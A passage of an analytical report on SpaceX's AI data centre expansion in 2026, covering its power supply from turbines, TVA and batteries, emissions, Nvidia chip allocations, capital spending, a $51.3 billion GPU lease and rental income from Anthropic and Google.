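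Transformers then raise the voltage of the generator's output. At a higher voltage, the same power needs less current, and the heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current. One gigawatt needs about 42,000 amperes at 13.8 kilovolts, a common generator voltage, and about 1,200 at the 500 kilovolts of TVA's largest lines. More transformers near the data halls lower the voltage to a few hundred volts. Power supplies in each rack convert this to direct current at about 50 volts, and small converters beside the GPU reduce it to around one volt.

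Nearly all the electricity that reaches the chips turns into heat. In a GB300 rack, liquid flows through metal plates on top of the chips and carries the heat to exchangers. Chillers or cooling towers then release it outside. The pumps need power as reliable as the chips' because a GPU drawing 1.4 kW overheats quickly without coolant.

### What supplies Memphis, Southaven and Starbase

| Source | Size | Status in early December 2026 |
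|---|---|---|
| City utility, both Memphis sites | Under 160 MW | Running |
| TVA connection to Colossus II | Almost 1 GW, according to Musk | Running, according to one local report |
| Southaven permanent gas plant | 1.2 GW from 41 turbines | Has an air permit, due by July 2027 |
| Southaven temporary turbines | 69 at the end of July, possibly about 1.2 GW | Leaving by 2027 |
| Joint venture with Solaris | 900 MW | Status unclear, may overlap with the Southaven plant |
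| Turbines at the first Colossus | 15 with permits | Backup |
| Mobile turbines bought in April 2026 | About $2 billion worth | Location undisclosed |
| Starbase | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The TVA connection is the largest recent addition and the hardest to verify. On 20 August TVA's board approved a request from MZX Tech, SpaceXAI's affiliate, for more than 100 MW. SpaceXAI agreed to build the lines and transformers, which presumably saves time, and to pay a new data centre rate that is 10% higher. On 29 November Musk posted that SpaceX was connecting Colossus II at 500 kilovolts for "almost a gigawatt of additional power". Voltgrid News found no confirmation from TVA of the size or the date, and pointed out that "connecting" doesn't mean the line is live.

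Two days later, Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the site had connected to the grid. It puts the added demand at nearly a gigawatt, which is so close to the figure in Musk's post that it may not be independent. The connection is probably working, but a new customer this large would normally increase its use in steps, so TVA may be supplying much less than a gigawatt for now.

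SpaceX added temporary turbines at Southaven so quickly that outside counts soon became outdated. Gizmodo reported that an April lawsuit concerned 27 turbines, and that the company added 19 between late March and early May. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, used regulators' emails to put the total at 59 in mid-July. Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, reported that the total had reached 69 by the end of that month and that SpaceXAI had agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove them all.

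The Southaven site had more than 1.2 GW in July, a year before the permanent plant of the same size is due. Most of that power must therefore have come from the temporary turbines. Sixty-nine turbines would produce 1.2 GW at an average of 17 MW each, which is a normal size for a trailer-mounted unit. The eight converted jet engines have permits, so they are probably among the 41 permanent turbines.

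If SpaceXAI removes the temporary turbines by the start of 2027 and finishes the permanent plant in July, Southaven could be short of power for several months, just when SpaceX wants to build fastest. The TVA connection would roughly cover the shortfall, but it couldn't also supply new data halls.

Heffernan lists SpaceX's 900 MW joint venture with Solaris, a turbine rental company, separately from the Southaven plant. Some of the venture's turbines may be the ones at Southaven, so adding the two figures could count them twice. The city supply, the TVA connection and the permanent plant come to about 2.4 GW without the venture and about 3.3 GW with it. Assuming cooling and electrical losses take 15%, that is enough for 2 GW to 2.8 GW of chips.

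SpaceX has not said how it will power Starbase. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe the company moving mobile turbines between sites, and the units leaving Southaven would be obvious candidates for Starbase. SpaceX also disclosed in its S-1 that it agreed in April to buy turbines, which could go there too.

### What the batteries do

During training, thousands of GPUs do the same calculations at the same time, stop to exchange results, and then start again. Their power use therefore rises and falls together, sometimes several times a minute or much faster. In a large cluster, demand can change by hundreds of megawatts within seconds. Power use is steadier during inference because requests arrive at different times.

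A turbine can't follow such quick changes well. When demand jumps, the generator becomes harder to turn and the shaft slows until the controls feed in more gas. When demand drops, the shaft speeds up. If this happens many times a day, it twists the shaft, wears out parts and can trigger a safety shutdown. The same changes can disturb a public grid, which has to keep its frequency very close to 60 cycles per second. Utilities often limit how quickly a large customer may change its demand.

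SpaceX's AI unit seems to have learned at the first Colossus that a data centre's changing load can damage gas turbines. Owen (2026), in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35*, summarises a CNBC documentary that describes this damage. The company went back to grid power there and kept gas and batteries as backup. Owen concludes that running without the grid failed for engineering reasons. This may be true of the first site in its early days, but Colossus II has since grown past a gigawatt mostly on turbines. The most likely explanation for the difference is better control of the load, largely through batteries.

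A battery can switch from charging to discharging in a fraction of a second. It absorbs the surplus power when the GPUs pause and supplies the extra power when they restart, so the load on the turbines stays nearly constant. Nvidia also builds some energy storage into the GB300's power supplies, which handles the fastest changes.

Smoothing a 500 MW swing that lasts ten seconds takes about 1.4 megawatt-hours. SpaceX is installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of battery storage at Colossus II, with more to come, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. That is over 4,000 times as much, so smoothing can't be the battery's only purpose.

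The battery's size makes more sense for backup. Its 5.9 gigawatt-hours could run a 2 GW load for about three hours, or somewhat less after conversion losses and the charge that operators keep in reserve. If turbines supplying 500 MW failed while everything else kept running, the battery could cover them for almost twelve hours, which is usually enough to start a spare or make a simple repair. It could also let SpaceX draw less from TVA on very hot or cold evenings, when the grid is under most strain.

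The three-hour figure assumes that the battery can deliver 2 GW at once. Batteries are limited in power as well as energy, and Tesla, which makes the units, sells versions that discharge over two hours and over four. 5.9 gigawatt-hours of the four-hour version could supply at most about 1.5 GW, so SpaceX would have to slow or stop some of the GPUs if all other power failed.

The battery has grown quickly. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counted 720 Tesla Megapacks in a satellite image from July, which would hold 2.8 gigawatt-hours at about 3.9 megawatt-hours each. In October, Heffernan put the capacity at 3.3 gigawatt-hours. Knuhtsen and colleagues think the site could soon have the largest battery installation in the world.

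A battery only stores electricity, and it returns slightly less than it takes in. It can cover short peaks in demand when supply is limited, but it will run out of charge if the average load exceeds the average supply.

### Why SpaceX wants more power than chips

The cost figures support Musk's argument that spare power is better than idle chips. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that the full cost of a gigawatt at SpaceX, including chips, is at least $22.5 billion. For comparison, Better Data Center Project notes that Anthropic recently paid $3.4 billion for commitments on 1.7 GW of gas generators, or $2 billion per gigawatt.

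If SpaceX had a gigawatt of GPUs but no power for them, it would lose $1 billion a month at the ordinary rent of $12 billion a year. Spare generators cost $2 billion per gigawatt, so they would pay for themselves if they prevented a two-month delay. On the August call, Musk guessed that Vera Rubin chips might earn $30 to $50 per watt. If he meant per year, the generators would pay for themselves by preventing a delay of just two to four weeks.

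GPUs also become outdated faster than turbines. A turbine is still useful for decades after waiting a year for chips, but a GPU that waits a year for power misses one of its best years, because newer models will soon do the same work with less electricity.

The calculation makes Musk's plan look a little better than it is, because it only includes generators. A finished hall with transformers, chillers and pipes costs several times as much per gigawatt as the generators alone, and SpaceX wants spare capacity in all of these. Even so, the hall keeps most of its value while it is idle. According to Bavto, the strategy depends on GPUs remaining the main cost and remaining hard to get. If turbines became scarcer than GPUs, SpaceX might not be able to buy a surplus at any reasonable price.

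SpaceX had little surplus power in mid-2026. With 1.4 GW of chips in June, it needed about 1.6 GW to run everything at full rated power. In July, the Southaven turbines and the city utility could supply a little under 1.4 GW, plus whatever the backup turbines at the first Colossus could produce. This was probably enough, because GPUs rarely all draw their rated power at once, but it left far less spare capacity than Musk had described to investors.

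### Whether the power matches the buildings

In early November, Knuhtsen and colleagues counted over 8 GW of power for over 9 GW of data centres, which implies a shortage of about 1 GW. Both figures are lower bounds, so the actual shortage could be several hundred megawatts larger or smaller. It also isn't clear whether the 9 GW includes cooling. If it covers only computing equipment, the sites would need about 10.4 GW, and the shortage could be more than 2 GW. Sites that depend on turbines also can't count on their full capacity, because some turbines are always out for maintenance and all of them produce less in hot weather, when cooling needs the most power.

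Other factors reduce the shortage. A building needs little power until it has chips, and SpaceX will fill these buildings over a year or more. GPUs also draw less than their rated power on average. If SemiAnalysis has not already counted the TVA connection, that connection alone would close most of a one-gigawatt gap.

The finding is compatible with Musk's aim of having more power than chips, because SemiAnalysis compared power with buildings. SpaceX had only about 2 GW of chips at the time, so by the end of 2027 it could have more building capacity than power and still have more power than chips.

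The shortage looks manageable for the buildings that analysts have already found, since SpaceX has time to add a gigawatt or two. It is a much bigger problem for the 13 GW target, because that many chips would need about 15 GW of supply. SpaceX would have to find roughly another 7 GW, equivalent to almost six more Southaven plants, and have it running within about fourteen months of the estimate. The 6 GW planned in Arizona would cover most of that, but the site needs $3.6 billion of grid upgrades, so it is unlikely to be ready in time.

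### The scarcest component

Turbines probably limit SpaceX more than any other component. The company has bought old jet engines, spent about $2 billion on mobile units in one agreement, and started casting its own turbine blades. It would have little reason to do all this if it could get new turbines quickly. On top of the 177 GW that data centre developers want for themselves, Better Data Center Project counts another 200 GW of fossil fuel plants under development for the American grid. Together these equal several years of output from all the world's large turbine makers, which also have other customers. Anthropic now competes with SpaceX for this equipment.

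Transformers are a close second as a limit on growth. Every source of power needs them, including TVA's, and 500-kilovolt transformers are among the slowest to make. SpaceXAI is responsible for providing the transformers for its TVA connection, so it would have to deal with any late delivery. If SpaceX turns to the grid for most of its growth, transformers could easily become the tighter limit.

Gas seems less scarce, but the pipelines that deliver it could become a problem. At 36% efficiency, a 1.2 GW plant at full output burns about 260 million cubic feet a day. Fifteen gigawatts of such plants would burn about 3.3 billion cubic feet a day, or between 3% and 4% of American gas consumption. The country produces enough gas for this, but few places have a pipeline with that much spare capacity, which is a good reason to spread the sites across Tennessee, Mississippi and Texas.

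### Carbon dioxide

A simple-cycle plant at 36% efficiency emits about half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If the permanent Southaven plant ran at full output all year, it would emit about 5.3 million tonnes. A combined-cycle plant would emit over a third less for the same electricity.

Better Data Center Project, which has the most detailed estimate for SpaceX's largest tenant, Anthropic, calculates that the company's US data centres could emit 32 million tonnes in 2028, with a range of 17 to 38 million. The project traced sites with a total capacity of 5.9 to 9.6 GW and estimated how much power each would actually use and which plants would supply it. The emissions range comes mostly from uncertainty about cooling and how heavily the chips will be used. At the project's average of roughly 0.48 tonnes per megawatt-hour, 32 million tonnes implies an average draw of 7.6 GW, or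 about 80% of the 9.6 GW capacity figure.

The project assumes that new demand on the grid makes gas and coal plants run harder, because in the short term wind, solar and nuclear plants can produce little more than they already do. It therefore attributes 87% of Anthropic's power to gas and 11% to coal. This is a sensible way to estimate the effect of adding a data centre, but it is less suitable for comparing Anthropic with Google, Microsoft and Meta. Those companies' reported emissions use the average mix of the local grid, which gives lower figures per unit of electricity. The estimate of 32 million tonnes is also slightly below the three companies' combined total of about 33 million, so Anthropic would exceed them only towards the top of the range.

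The published estimate doesn't give a total for each supplier. Anthropic's estimated 1 to 1.6 GW at SpaceX is 10% to 17% of 9.6 GW, and the same share of the emissions would be roughly 3 to 5 million tonnes. The true share could be a little higher because SpaceX relies heavily on simple-cycle turbines. Better Data Center Project expects Anthropic to get about 2.5 GW from on-site gas across all its suppliers, 80% of it from simple-cycle turbines and engines.

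If Anthropic leaves SpaceX in 2027, none of these emissions would count as Anthropic's in 2028. Total emissions would hardly change, since SpaceX would probably rent the same chips to someone else or use them for Grok. If Anthropic took another 10 GW, and SpaceX powered it with the same kind of turbines at 80% of full load, the extra emissions would be about 35 million tonnes a year before cooling, more than the project's central estimate for the whole company.

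### Local air pollution

Gas turbines also emit nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide, formaldehyde and fine particles. Nitrogen oxides react in sunlight to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog, which aggravates asthma. Unlike carbon dioxide, these pollutants do most of their harm within a few miles to a few tens of miles of the turbine. Stanciuc reports that about 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black, which is one reason the dispute over the turbines came to involve civil rights as well as the environment.

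The amount of nitrogen oxides a turbine emits depends heavily on its controls. A catalyst in the exhaust can reduce them to about 2.5 parts per million, while a turbine without one might emit 25. For a 1.2 GW simple-cycle plant running all year, this is the difference between roughly 400 tonnes and 4,200 tonnes, which is why catalysts matter so much to the neighbours. These figures are calculated from typical equipment, not measured at Southaven, where many turbines ran for only part of the year.

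It is also hard to estimate pollution from the number of turbines without knowing which are running. In February, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) showed with aerial images that turbines at Southaven were operating. The images are good evidence for the days when the drone flew, but calculating yearly emissions would require running hours or continuous measurements from the stacks.

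Replacing the temporary turbines with permanent ones should reduce pollution per unit of electricity if the permanent ones have better controls, but it may not eliminate the problem. Tom's Hardware reported concern about carbon monoxide from the converted jet engines, and permits that allow a 25% higher limit for pollutants. The TVA connection would move some of the pollution from Southaven to the areas around TVA's gas and coal plants.

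## Chips, spending and who carries the risk

To add 10 GW in 2027, SpaceX would probably have to take more than half of the racks that analysts expect Nvidia to ship that year, and spend between $225 billion and $350 billion. The existing rental business looks much safer than the expansion, because by the time the current tenants can leave, in spring 2027, they will have paid about as much as their chips seem to have cost.

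### How many chips SpaceX can get

Musk expects SpaceX to keep installing chips in 2027 at its late-2026 pace of about 200,000 GB300s a month. That would add 4.7 GW over the year, less than half of what SpaceX needs.

Moving to Vera Rubin narrows the gap, because each chip will probably draw more power. If a 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack draws 190 to 230 kW, compared with up to 140 kW for a GB300 rack, 200,000 of the new GPUs a month would add 6.3 to 7.7 GW in a year.

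The expansion also depends on Nvidia supplying the chips. In August SpaceX told analysts it had an "understanding" that it would receive a very significant percentage of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027. An understanding is weaker than an order, and neither company has published a quantity.

Nomura calculates that SpaceX may need up to 30,000 Vera Rubin racks in 2027 to meet its target, according to TMTPost. That would be 40% of the 75,000 NVL72 racks Nomura expects Nvidia to ship, the top of its 20% to 40% range for SpaceX's share. *SpaceX leva 20 mil racks da Nvidia Vera Rubin* ("SpaceX takes 20,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin racks"; Rockweew, 2026) reports another analyst's view that Musk wanted 30,000 racks and got 20,000, which would still make SpaceX the largest AI buyer of 2027.

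| Deliveries in 2027 | Racks | GPUs | Capacity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomura, 20% of Nvidia's racks | 15,000 | 1.1 million | 2.9 to 3.5 GW |
| Analyst cited by Rockweew | 20,000 | 1.4 million | 3.8 to 4.6 GW |
| 200,000 GB300s a month | 33,000 | 2.4 million | 4.7 GW |
| Nomura, 40% of Nvidia's racks | 30,000 | 2.2 million | 5.7 to 6.9 GW |
| 200,000 Vera Rubin GPUs a month | 33,000 | 2.4 million | 6.3 to 7.7 GW |
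| Needed for 10 GW | 43,000 to 53,000 | 3.1 to 3.8 million | 10 GW |

The table counts every rack as a Vera Rubin, except in the GB300 row. Nomura's 30,000 racks would have to draw 333 kW each to reach 10 GW, so Nomura may be counting on other chips too. If SpaceX kept installing GB300s at October's pace until June 2027, they would add 2.3 GW. Adding 30,000 Vera Rubin racks would bring that to between 8 and 9.2 GW. Adding 20,000 instead would bring it to between 6.1 and 6.9 GW, and SpaceX would end the year with a total of 8.6 to 9.9 GW. Chip supply therefore suggests a result near the top of the range implied by the building pace, and well below 13 GW.

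Late chip deliveries are a further risk. EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) reports that Nomura cut its 2026 estimate for the Rubin family to 1.63 million units, partly because of production constraints. SpaceX has standardised on Vera Rubin, so it would have little to put in its new data halls if the first systems came late.

Tenants may also have to wait for chips. Musk plans to build a training cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubin chips by the end of the second quarter, mainly to improve Grok, according to 金融界. If those are GPUs, the cluster needs about 6,100 racks and 1.2 to 1.4 GW of power. It would use almost a third of a 20,000-rack allocation, at the time of year when the chips are hardest to get.

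### Memory as the limiting part

A GPU running an AI model has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so the manufacturer mounts stacks of very fast memory right beside the processor. Without enough of these stacks, Nvidia can't finish its GPUs, even if it has enough processors.

Musk called memory the limiting factor in August, when he contrasted 20% growth in memory output with a tripling of demand. By October he said that power, cooling and other infrastructure held back AI deployment more than chips did. Both can be true, since the first remark was about the whole industry and the second led into his point about SpaceX's advantage in construction. But Nomura's forecasts fit the August remark better. Nomura expects Nvidia to ship 60,000 NVL72 racks in 2026 and 75,000 in 2027, a rise of 25%, close to the 20% Musk gave for memory.

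If that forecast is right, SpaceX can only expand this quickly by taking chips that other companies would have bought. Even at the low end of Nomura's range, SpaceX would take 15,000 racks, equal to the entire increase in Nvidia's output.

A memory shortage raises both the price of the chips SpaceX still has to buy and the rent it can charge for those it already owns. With about 2 GW installed and 10 GW to buy, SpaceX is more exposed to the higher chip prices, unless it can pass the cost on to tenants.

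### Spending in 2026 and where the money came from

| 2026 | Capital spending | AI part | Adjusted EBITDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $10.1 billion | $7.7 billion | – |
| Second quarter | $18.4 billion | $15.8 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Third quarter | $19.6 billion | – | $8.8 billion |
| Fourth quarter, forecast | $35 billion to $40 billion | – | – |

Adjusted EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs, such as pay in shares. It is a rough guide to how much cash a business produces. SpaceX's capital spending should be between $83 billion and $88 billion in 2026, about four times the $20.7 billion it spent in 2025.

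SpaceX's second-quarter spending surprised investors. It was more than six times the $2.83 billion spent a year earlier (SiliconANGLE, 2026). An S&P Global analyst told Fortune (2026) that spending in the AI segment was more than double what the market had expected, but S&P's later figures in *SpaceX postQ* put it 47.5% above forecasts (Patra and Kapadia, 2026).

On the August call, Johnsen told analysts to expect the next two quarters to look much like the second. The third did, but in October SpaceX roughly doubled its guidance for the fourth. *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the shares rose more than 8% in late trading that day. Investors seem to have minded the spending less once revenue was arriving. Sales had reached $14.6 billion, and an operating loss had turned into a profit of $2.8 billion.

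Most of the cash for this spending came from SpaceX's stock market listing. The company also sold $25 billion of bonds, with an average interest rate of 5.855% and an average life of 11.7 years. It used part of the money to repay a $20 billion bridge loan, so the bonds mostly replaced short-term debt. At the end of June SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and marketable securities.

SpaceX's operations cover a growing share of its capital spending, but still less than half. Even if adjusted EBITDA doubled in the fourth quarter, it would total about $26 billion for the second half of the year, while capital spending would be $55 billion to $60 billion. SpaceX would then have roughly $70 billion left at the start of 2027, before paying for interest, tax and acquisitions.

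### The $51.3 billion chip lease

SpaceX has found a way to buy many of its Vera Rubin chips without paying for them on delivery. Reports have valued the arrangement at $40 billion, $44 billion and $51.3 billion, but these are almost certainly stages of one deal:

- **26 October:** SpaceX announced a commitment of about $40 billion from the investment firm Apollo. Reuters' *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing* (2026) reported that each lease would run a little over five years.
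- **20 November:** Apollo and the bank Goldman Sachs priced about $44 billion of notes to pay for the chips, after strong demand from investors, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo, Goldman Sachs Price Approximately $44 Billion in SpaceX GPU Notes* (2026).
- **1 December:** SpaceX signed a lease for up to $51.3 billion of equipment and disclosed it three days later.

The $51.3 billion lease and the notes appear to be the same financing. SpaceX pays 15% of the $51.3 billion itself, and the other 85%, or $43.6 billion, is almost exactly what the notes were meant to raise. Faisal's *SpaceX Signs $51.3 Billion GPU Lease With Apollo* (2026) also treats the lease as the final form of the October commitment. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) calls the lease another large funding channel, which could give the impression that SpaceX has raised $95 billion.

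Under the deal described in *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026), an entity managed by an Apollo affiliate buys the chips in batches. SpaceX pays 15% before each purchase, or $7.7 billion in all. Once a batch's lease begins, SpaceX pays one-nineteenth of the financed cost every quarter, plus interest at about 8.28%. After nineteen quarters it can buy the chips for a nominal sum. To leave early, it must repay the remaining balance and compensate the lender.

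With every batch running, the payments would start at about $3.2 billion a quarter and fall slowly as SpaceX repays the debt. Interest would total roughly $9 billion, so SpaceX would pay about $60 billion for $51.3 billion of equipment.

The terms became more favourable to the lender between October and December. The first version required no initial payment and spread the cost over twenty quarters. The interest rate is also well above what SpaceX paid on its bonds in June, even though those bonds run for more than twice as long. Investors probably want a higher rate for lending against chips that lose value quickly, though borrowing also became harder for data centre companies in the autumn.

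SpaceX has leased chips before. Pau and Weinberg report in *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year* that the company's debt rose from $14 billion to about $23 billion during 2025, much of it connected with an AI equipment lease from the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. Reuters' *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* puts the AI lease obligations involving Valor at $20 billion.

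SpaceX hasn't disclosed how many chips the new lease covers. If the computing equipment for one gigawatt costs $20 billion to $30 billion, the lease would cover equipment for 1.7 to 2.6 GW, or about a fifth of the 10 GW.

### Does new compute pay for itself within a year?

Johnsen told analysts in August that new compute was earning back its cost in less than a year. At an investment conference in November, Musk said SpaceX was getting $50 billion of yearly revenue from a $35 billion investment, according to IT之家. At that rate, revenue would match the investment in 8.4 months. IT之家's report doesn't make clear what the two sums refer to.

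Musk may have meant one gigawatt. If his August guess of $30 to $50 per watt was a yearly figure, a gigawatt would bring in up to $50 billion a year.

Musk may also have meant the contracts SpaceX already has. From December, the fees from Anthropic, Google and Reflection will come to $50 billion a year. Based on the earlier estimates of their chips, the three rent between 1.3 GW and 1.9 GW. At Cape Fear Advisors' minimum of $22.5 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would have cost $29 billion to $44 billion. This reading seems more likely, because it matches both of Musk's figures and he was talking about revenue SpaceX was already getting.

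On either reading, the comparison leaves out electricity, staff, repairs, interest and tax, but these don't change the result very much. Electricity for a gigawatt costs about $0.5 billion a year at $60 per megawatt-hour, and interest on $35 billion at 8.28% is $2.9 billion a year. Subtracting $4 billion a year for such costs lengthens the payback from 8.4 months to about nine.

The time needed to get a data centre running matters more. Musk said at the same conference that this takes SpaceX eight to nine months. SpaceX spends much of the money during those months, so it would recover its investment about a year and a half after starting work. The calculation also depends on a tenant moving in immediately and continuing to pay today's rent.

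The AI segment's accounts show a slower payback. Its adjusted EBITDA was $4.95 billion in the third quarter, or about $20 billion a year. At that rate, it would take about two years to recover the roughly $42 billion the segment spent on capital equipment from 2023 to June 2026. This is a harsh test because the segment also pays for Grok's development and some of the equipment was not yet earning anything, but it is relevant to shareholders, who own the whole segment and not only its best contracts.

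### What 10 GW would cost to build and to rent

At the Cape Fear Advisors minimum, 10 GW would cost $225 billion. SpaceX's own spending suggests a higher figure. If AI keeps its second-quarter share of that spending, 86%, SpaceX will spend $63 billion to $67 billion on AI between April and December while adding 1.5 to 2 GW, or between $31 billion and $45 billion per gigawatt. The lower end is probably closer to the true cost, because some of this money pays for halls and equipment that won't start working until 2027. At $35 billion per gigawatt, 10 GW would cost $350 billion.

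SpaceX has only part of that. It might start the year with $70 billion in cash and receive $44 billion from the chip lease. If revenue reaches the $100 billion annual rate that SpaceX expects for December, and 60% of it remains as adjusted EBITDA, as in the third quarter, operations would add $60 billion. That would bring the total to $174 billion, leaving SpaceX between $50 billion and $175 billion short. Rent from capacity that opens during 2027 could cover some of the gap, but SpaceX would have to borrow more or issue new shares for the rest, and it also has to fund its rockets and satellites.

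The rent on 10 GW depends enormously on the price per gigawatt:

| Yearly rent per GW | Rent for 10 GW | Compared with Anthropic's revenue | Compared with its SpaceX fees | Months to recover $22.5 billion to $35 billion per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 billion (ordinary rate) | $120 billion | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 23 to 35 |
| $28 billion (Anthropic's original rate) | $280 billion | 4.1 times | 7.5 times | 10 to 15 |
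| $30 billion (Musk's low guess) | $300 billion | 4.4 times | 8.1 times | 9 to 14 |
| $45 billion (Google's rate) | $450 billion | 6.6 times | 12 times | 6 to 9 |
| $50 billion (Musk's high guess) | $500 billion | 7.4 times | 13 times | 5 to 8 |

The comparisons use Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, equivalent to $68 billion a year, and the $37 billion a year it will pay SpaceX from December. They leave out running costs.

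Anthropic could not pay any of these rents from its current income. The new capacity would bring in revenue, and if SemiAnalysis's estimate of over $100 billion a year per gigawatt is right, Anthropic could afford even a rent of $50 billion per gigawatt. But that estimate implies $1 trillion a year in extra sales, about fifteen times Anthropic's current sales. In Cape Fear Advisors' fast case, where revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter, Anthropic's annualised revenue would reach $316 billion by the third quarter of 2027. The ordinary rent would then take 38% of its revenue, and the rent at Musk's low guess would take 95%.

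SpaceX and Anthropic therefore need quite different prices. At $12 billion per gigawatt, a fast-growing Anthropic could conceivably afford the expansion, but SpaceX would wait two to three years to recover its money. To recover it in less than a year, SpaceX would have to charge a price that Anthropic could hardly afford on 10 GW. Adding that much supply would also tend to push the price down.

### How much of the AI revenue is rent

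The AI segment sells advertising and subscriptions on X, access to Grok, and the programming assistant Cursor, whose maker SpaceX has bought. SpaceX reported the rental revenue separately for the second quarter.

It did not do so in the third quarter, when the segment's revenue reached $7.56 billion. Of this, $7.02 billion came from a category that combines rent with Cursor and Grok. Customer B, almost certainly Anthropic, paid about $5.0 billion, and Reflection's fee would have added $0.45 billion. Rent was therefore between about $5.5 billion and $7 billion, or 38% to 48% of SpaceX's total revenue.

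Udinmwen put the share at more than half, which is probably the share for the whole AI segment (52%). However, rent alone may soon make up more than half of total revenue. The three tenants' fees come to $4.17 billion in December, and total revenue that month would be $8.3 billion at an annual rate of $100 billion.

After depreciation and other costs, the segment made an operating profit of $431 million in the third quarter. The Next Web reported a loss of $1.26 billion for the second quarter. Rent accounts for most of the improvement.

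### Dependence on Anthropic

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter and had overtaken the US government as its largest customer. Only one other customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue. 杨, in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元* ("SpaceX's largest single customer revealed, with Anthropic paying over $3 billion a month"), puts that customer's share at 16.6% and thinks it may be several government agencies combined.

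SpaceX will depend more on Anthropic when the full fee starts. Anthropic's $3.1 billion would be 37% of December's expected revenue and about three-quarters of the rent. SpaceX argued in June that it did not depend on this contract, but that is harder to believe now.

Part of this revenue may come from another short commitment. In August, SpaceX told analysts that it had just contracted an additional $6.7 billion of rental revenue over six months, starting in October, but it did not name the customer. The six months end in March 2027, when the non-cancelable period of Anthropic's second agreement also ends, so the $6.7 billion could well be the guaranteed part of that agreement.

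### Long-lived chips and short contracts

SpaceX has to pay for its leased chips for almost five years, while its tenants can leave on 90 days' notice once their opening periods end. The business can still be profitable if the chips stay rented, or if tenants pay enough to cover the chips that sit idle.

SpaceX has charged a high rate for the capacity that tenants already use. Anthropic is committed to paying between $25 billion and $32 billion, counting from May. Google is committed to paying $5.5 billion at the full rate, and Reflection at least $1.2 billion. SpaceX should therefore collect $32 billion to $39 billion even if all three leave as soon as they can. If Musk's $35 billion is what this capacity cost, SpaceX will have recovered roughly the whole investment, before running costs, and will still own working chips.

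The leased Vera Rubins are riskier, but SpaceX doesn't need to charge a very high rent to cover the lease payments. If the chips provide 1.7 to 2.6 GW, the payments of $12.8 billion a year equal $5 billion to $7.5 billion per gigawatt. SpaceX could cover them by renting out 40% to 60% of the chips at the ordinary rate, though it would also have to pay for the building and the power.

SpaceX could probably make the lease payments for a while with no tenants. Starlink and the rest of the connectivity business produced adjusted EBITDA of $3.5 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than three months of lease payments. Musk says these earnings are why SpaceX can still borrow. In October he said that debt markets had closed to almost every company without substantial revenue outside AI data centres, and predicted that many of the 200 or more small firms renting out GPUs would fail or merge.

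Starlink could not support the whole expansion in the same way. Suppose SpaceX spends $350 billion on 10 GW and rents out half of it at the ordinary rate. It would receive $60 billion a year in rent and need almost six years to recover the cost, which is longer than the lease on the chips. By then, newer chips would probably have pushed the rent down.

SpaceX's shareholders would bear most of that loss. Investors in the $44 billion of notes would lose money only if SpaceX stopped paying, but whatever caused that would also have reduced the value of the chips securing their loan. Nvidia receives its money on delivery, so its loss would be in future orders. Anthropic could give notice to SpaceX, though it would still owe the minimum payments it has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

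If chips stay scarce, SpaceX gains the most, because it can raise its tenants' rent at short notice. Nvidia and the memory makers would also gain by charging more for new chips.

Both effects would be much larger in a 10 GW contract. Ninety days of rent at the ordinary rate would be about $30 billion, or roughly a tenth of what SpaceX would have spent. Lenders would probably want Anthropic to commit for several years before they financed data centres on that scale. A long commitment would also protect Anthropic from sudden price increases, which may be the strongest reason for both companies to give up the 90-day clause.

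### Who could replace Anthropic

Google is the obvious candidate. Musk said on 28 November that it wanted to rent more, without giving an amount. Part of the reason is a shortage of compute at Google's cloud business. A month earlier, the parent company's chief financial officer had told investors that the shortage had led the business to start using outside suppliers late in the third quarter, and that it would use more of them in the fourth.

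TMTPost points out that Google calls this "bridging capacity", which suggests that it plans to stop renting when its own data centres are ready. Google is investing $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, much of it in technical infrastructure. It would also have to add more than three times what it now rents from SpaceX to replace Anthropic's fee. Google could therefore help fill the data centres in 2027, but it is doubtful that it would keep renting the chips until about 2032, when SpaceX is due to finish paying for them.

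Microsoft has shown interest too, but it also has a large building programme of its own. Replacing Anthropic would take more than twenty contracts the size of Reflection's.

Some demand might come from Tesla, Musk's car company, which was close to a merger agreement with SpaceX in late November. Tesla trains software for self-driving cars and humanoid robots, but it plans to have only 400 MW of its own training compute by the end of 2026, which is 4% of the capacity SpaceX wants to add.

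### Rents for small and large clusters

Musk said that rents were falling for clusters of under 5,000 GPUs and rising for large ones, an account that favours SpaceX. He added that SpaceX's average rent per GPU was still rising. Small clusters are easier to replace because a customer who needs 2,000 GPUs can choose among many suppliers.

Large clusters might not stay scarce if SpaceX succeeds. Under its plan, it would have about 6.5 GW to rent out at the end of 2027, enough for a dozen or more clusters of 200,000 GPUs. SpaceX can divide a large cluster among many small customers, but they would pay the lower price. Musk has also broadly agreed with Palihapitiya's prediction that more compute than expected will sit idle in 2027. They were talking mainly about weaker companies with late data centres, but idle chips anywhere put downward pressure on rents.

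### Whether Grok could use the chips

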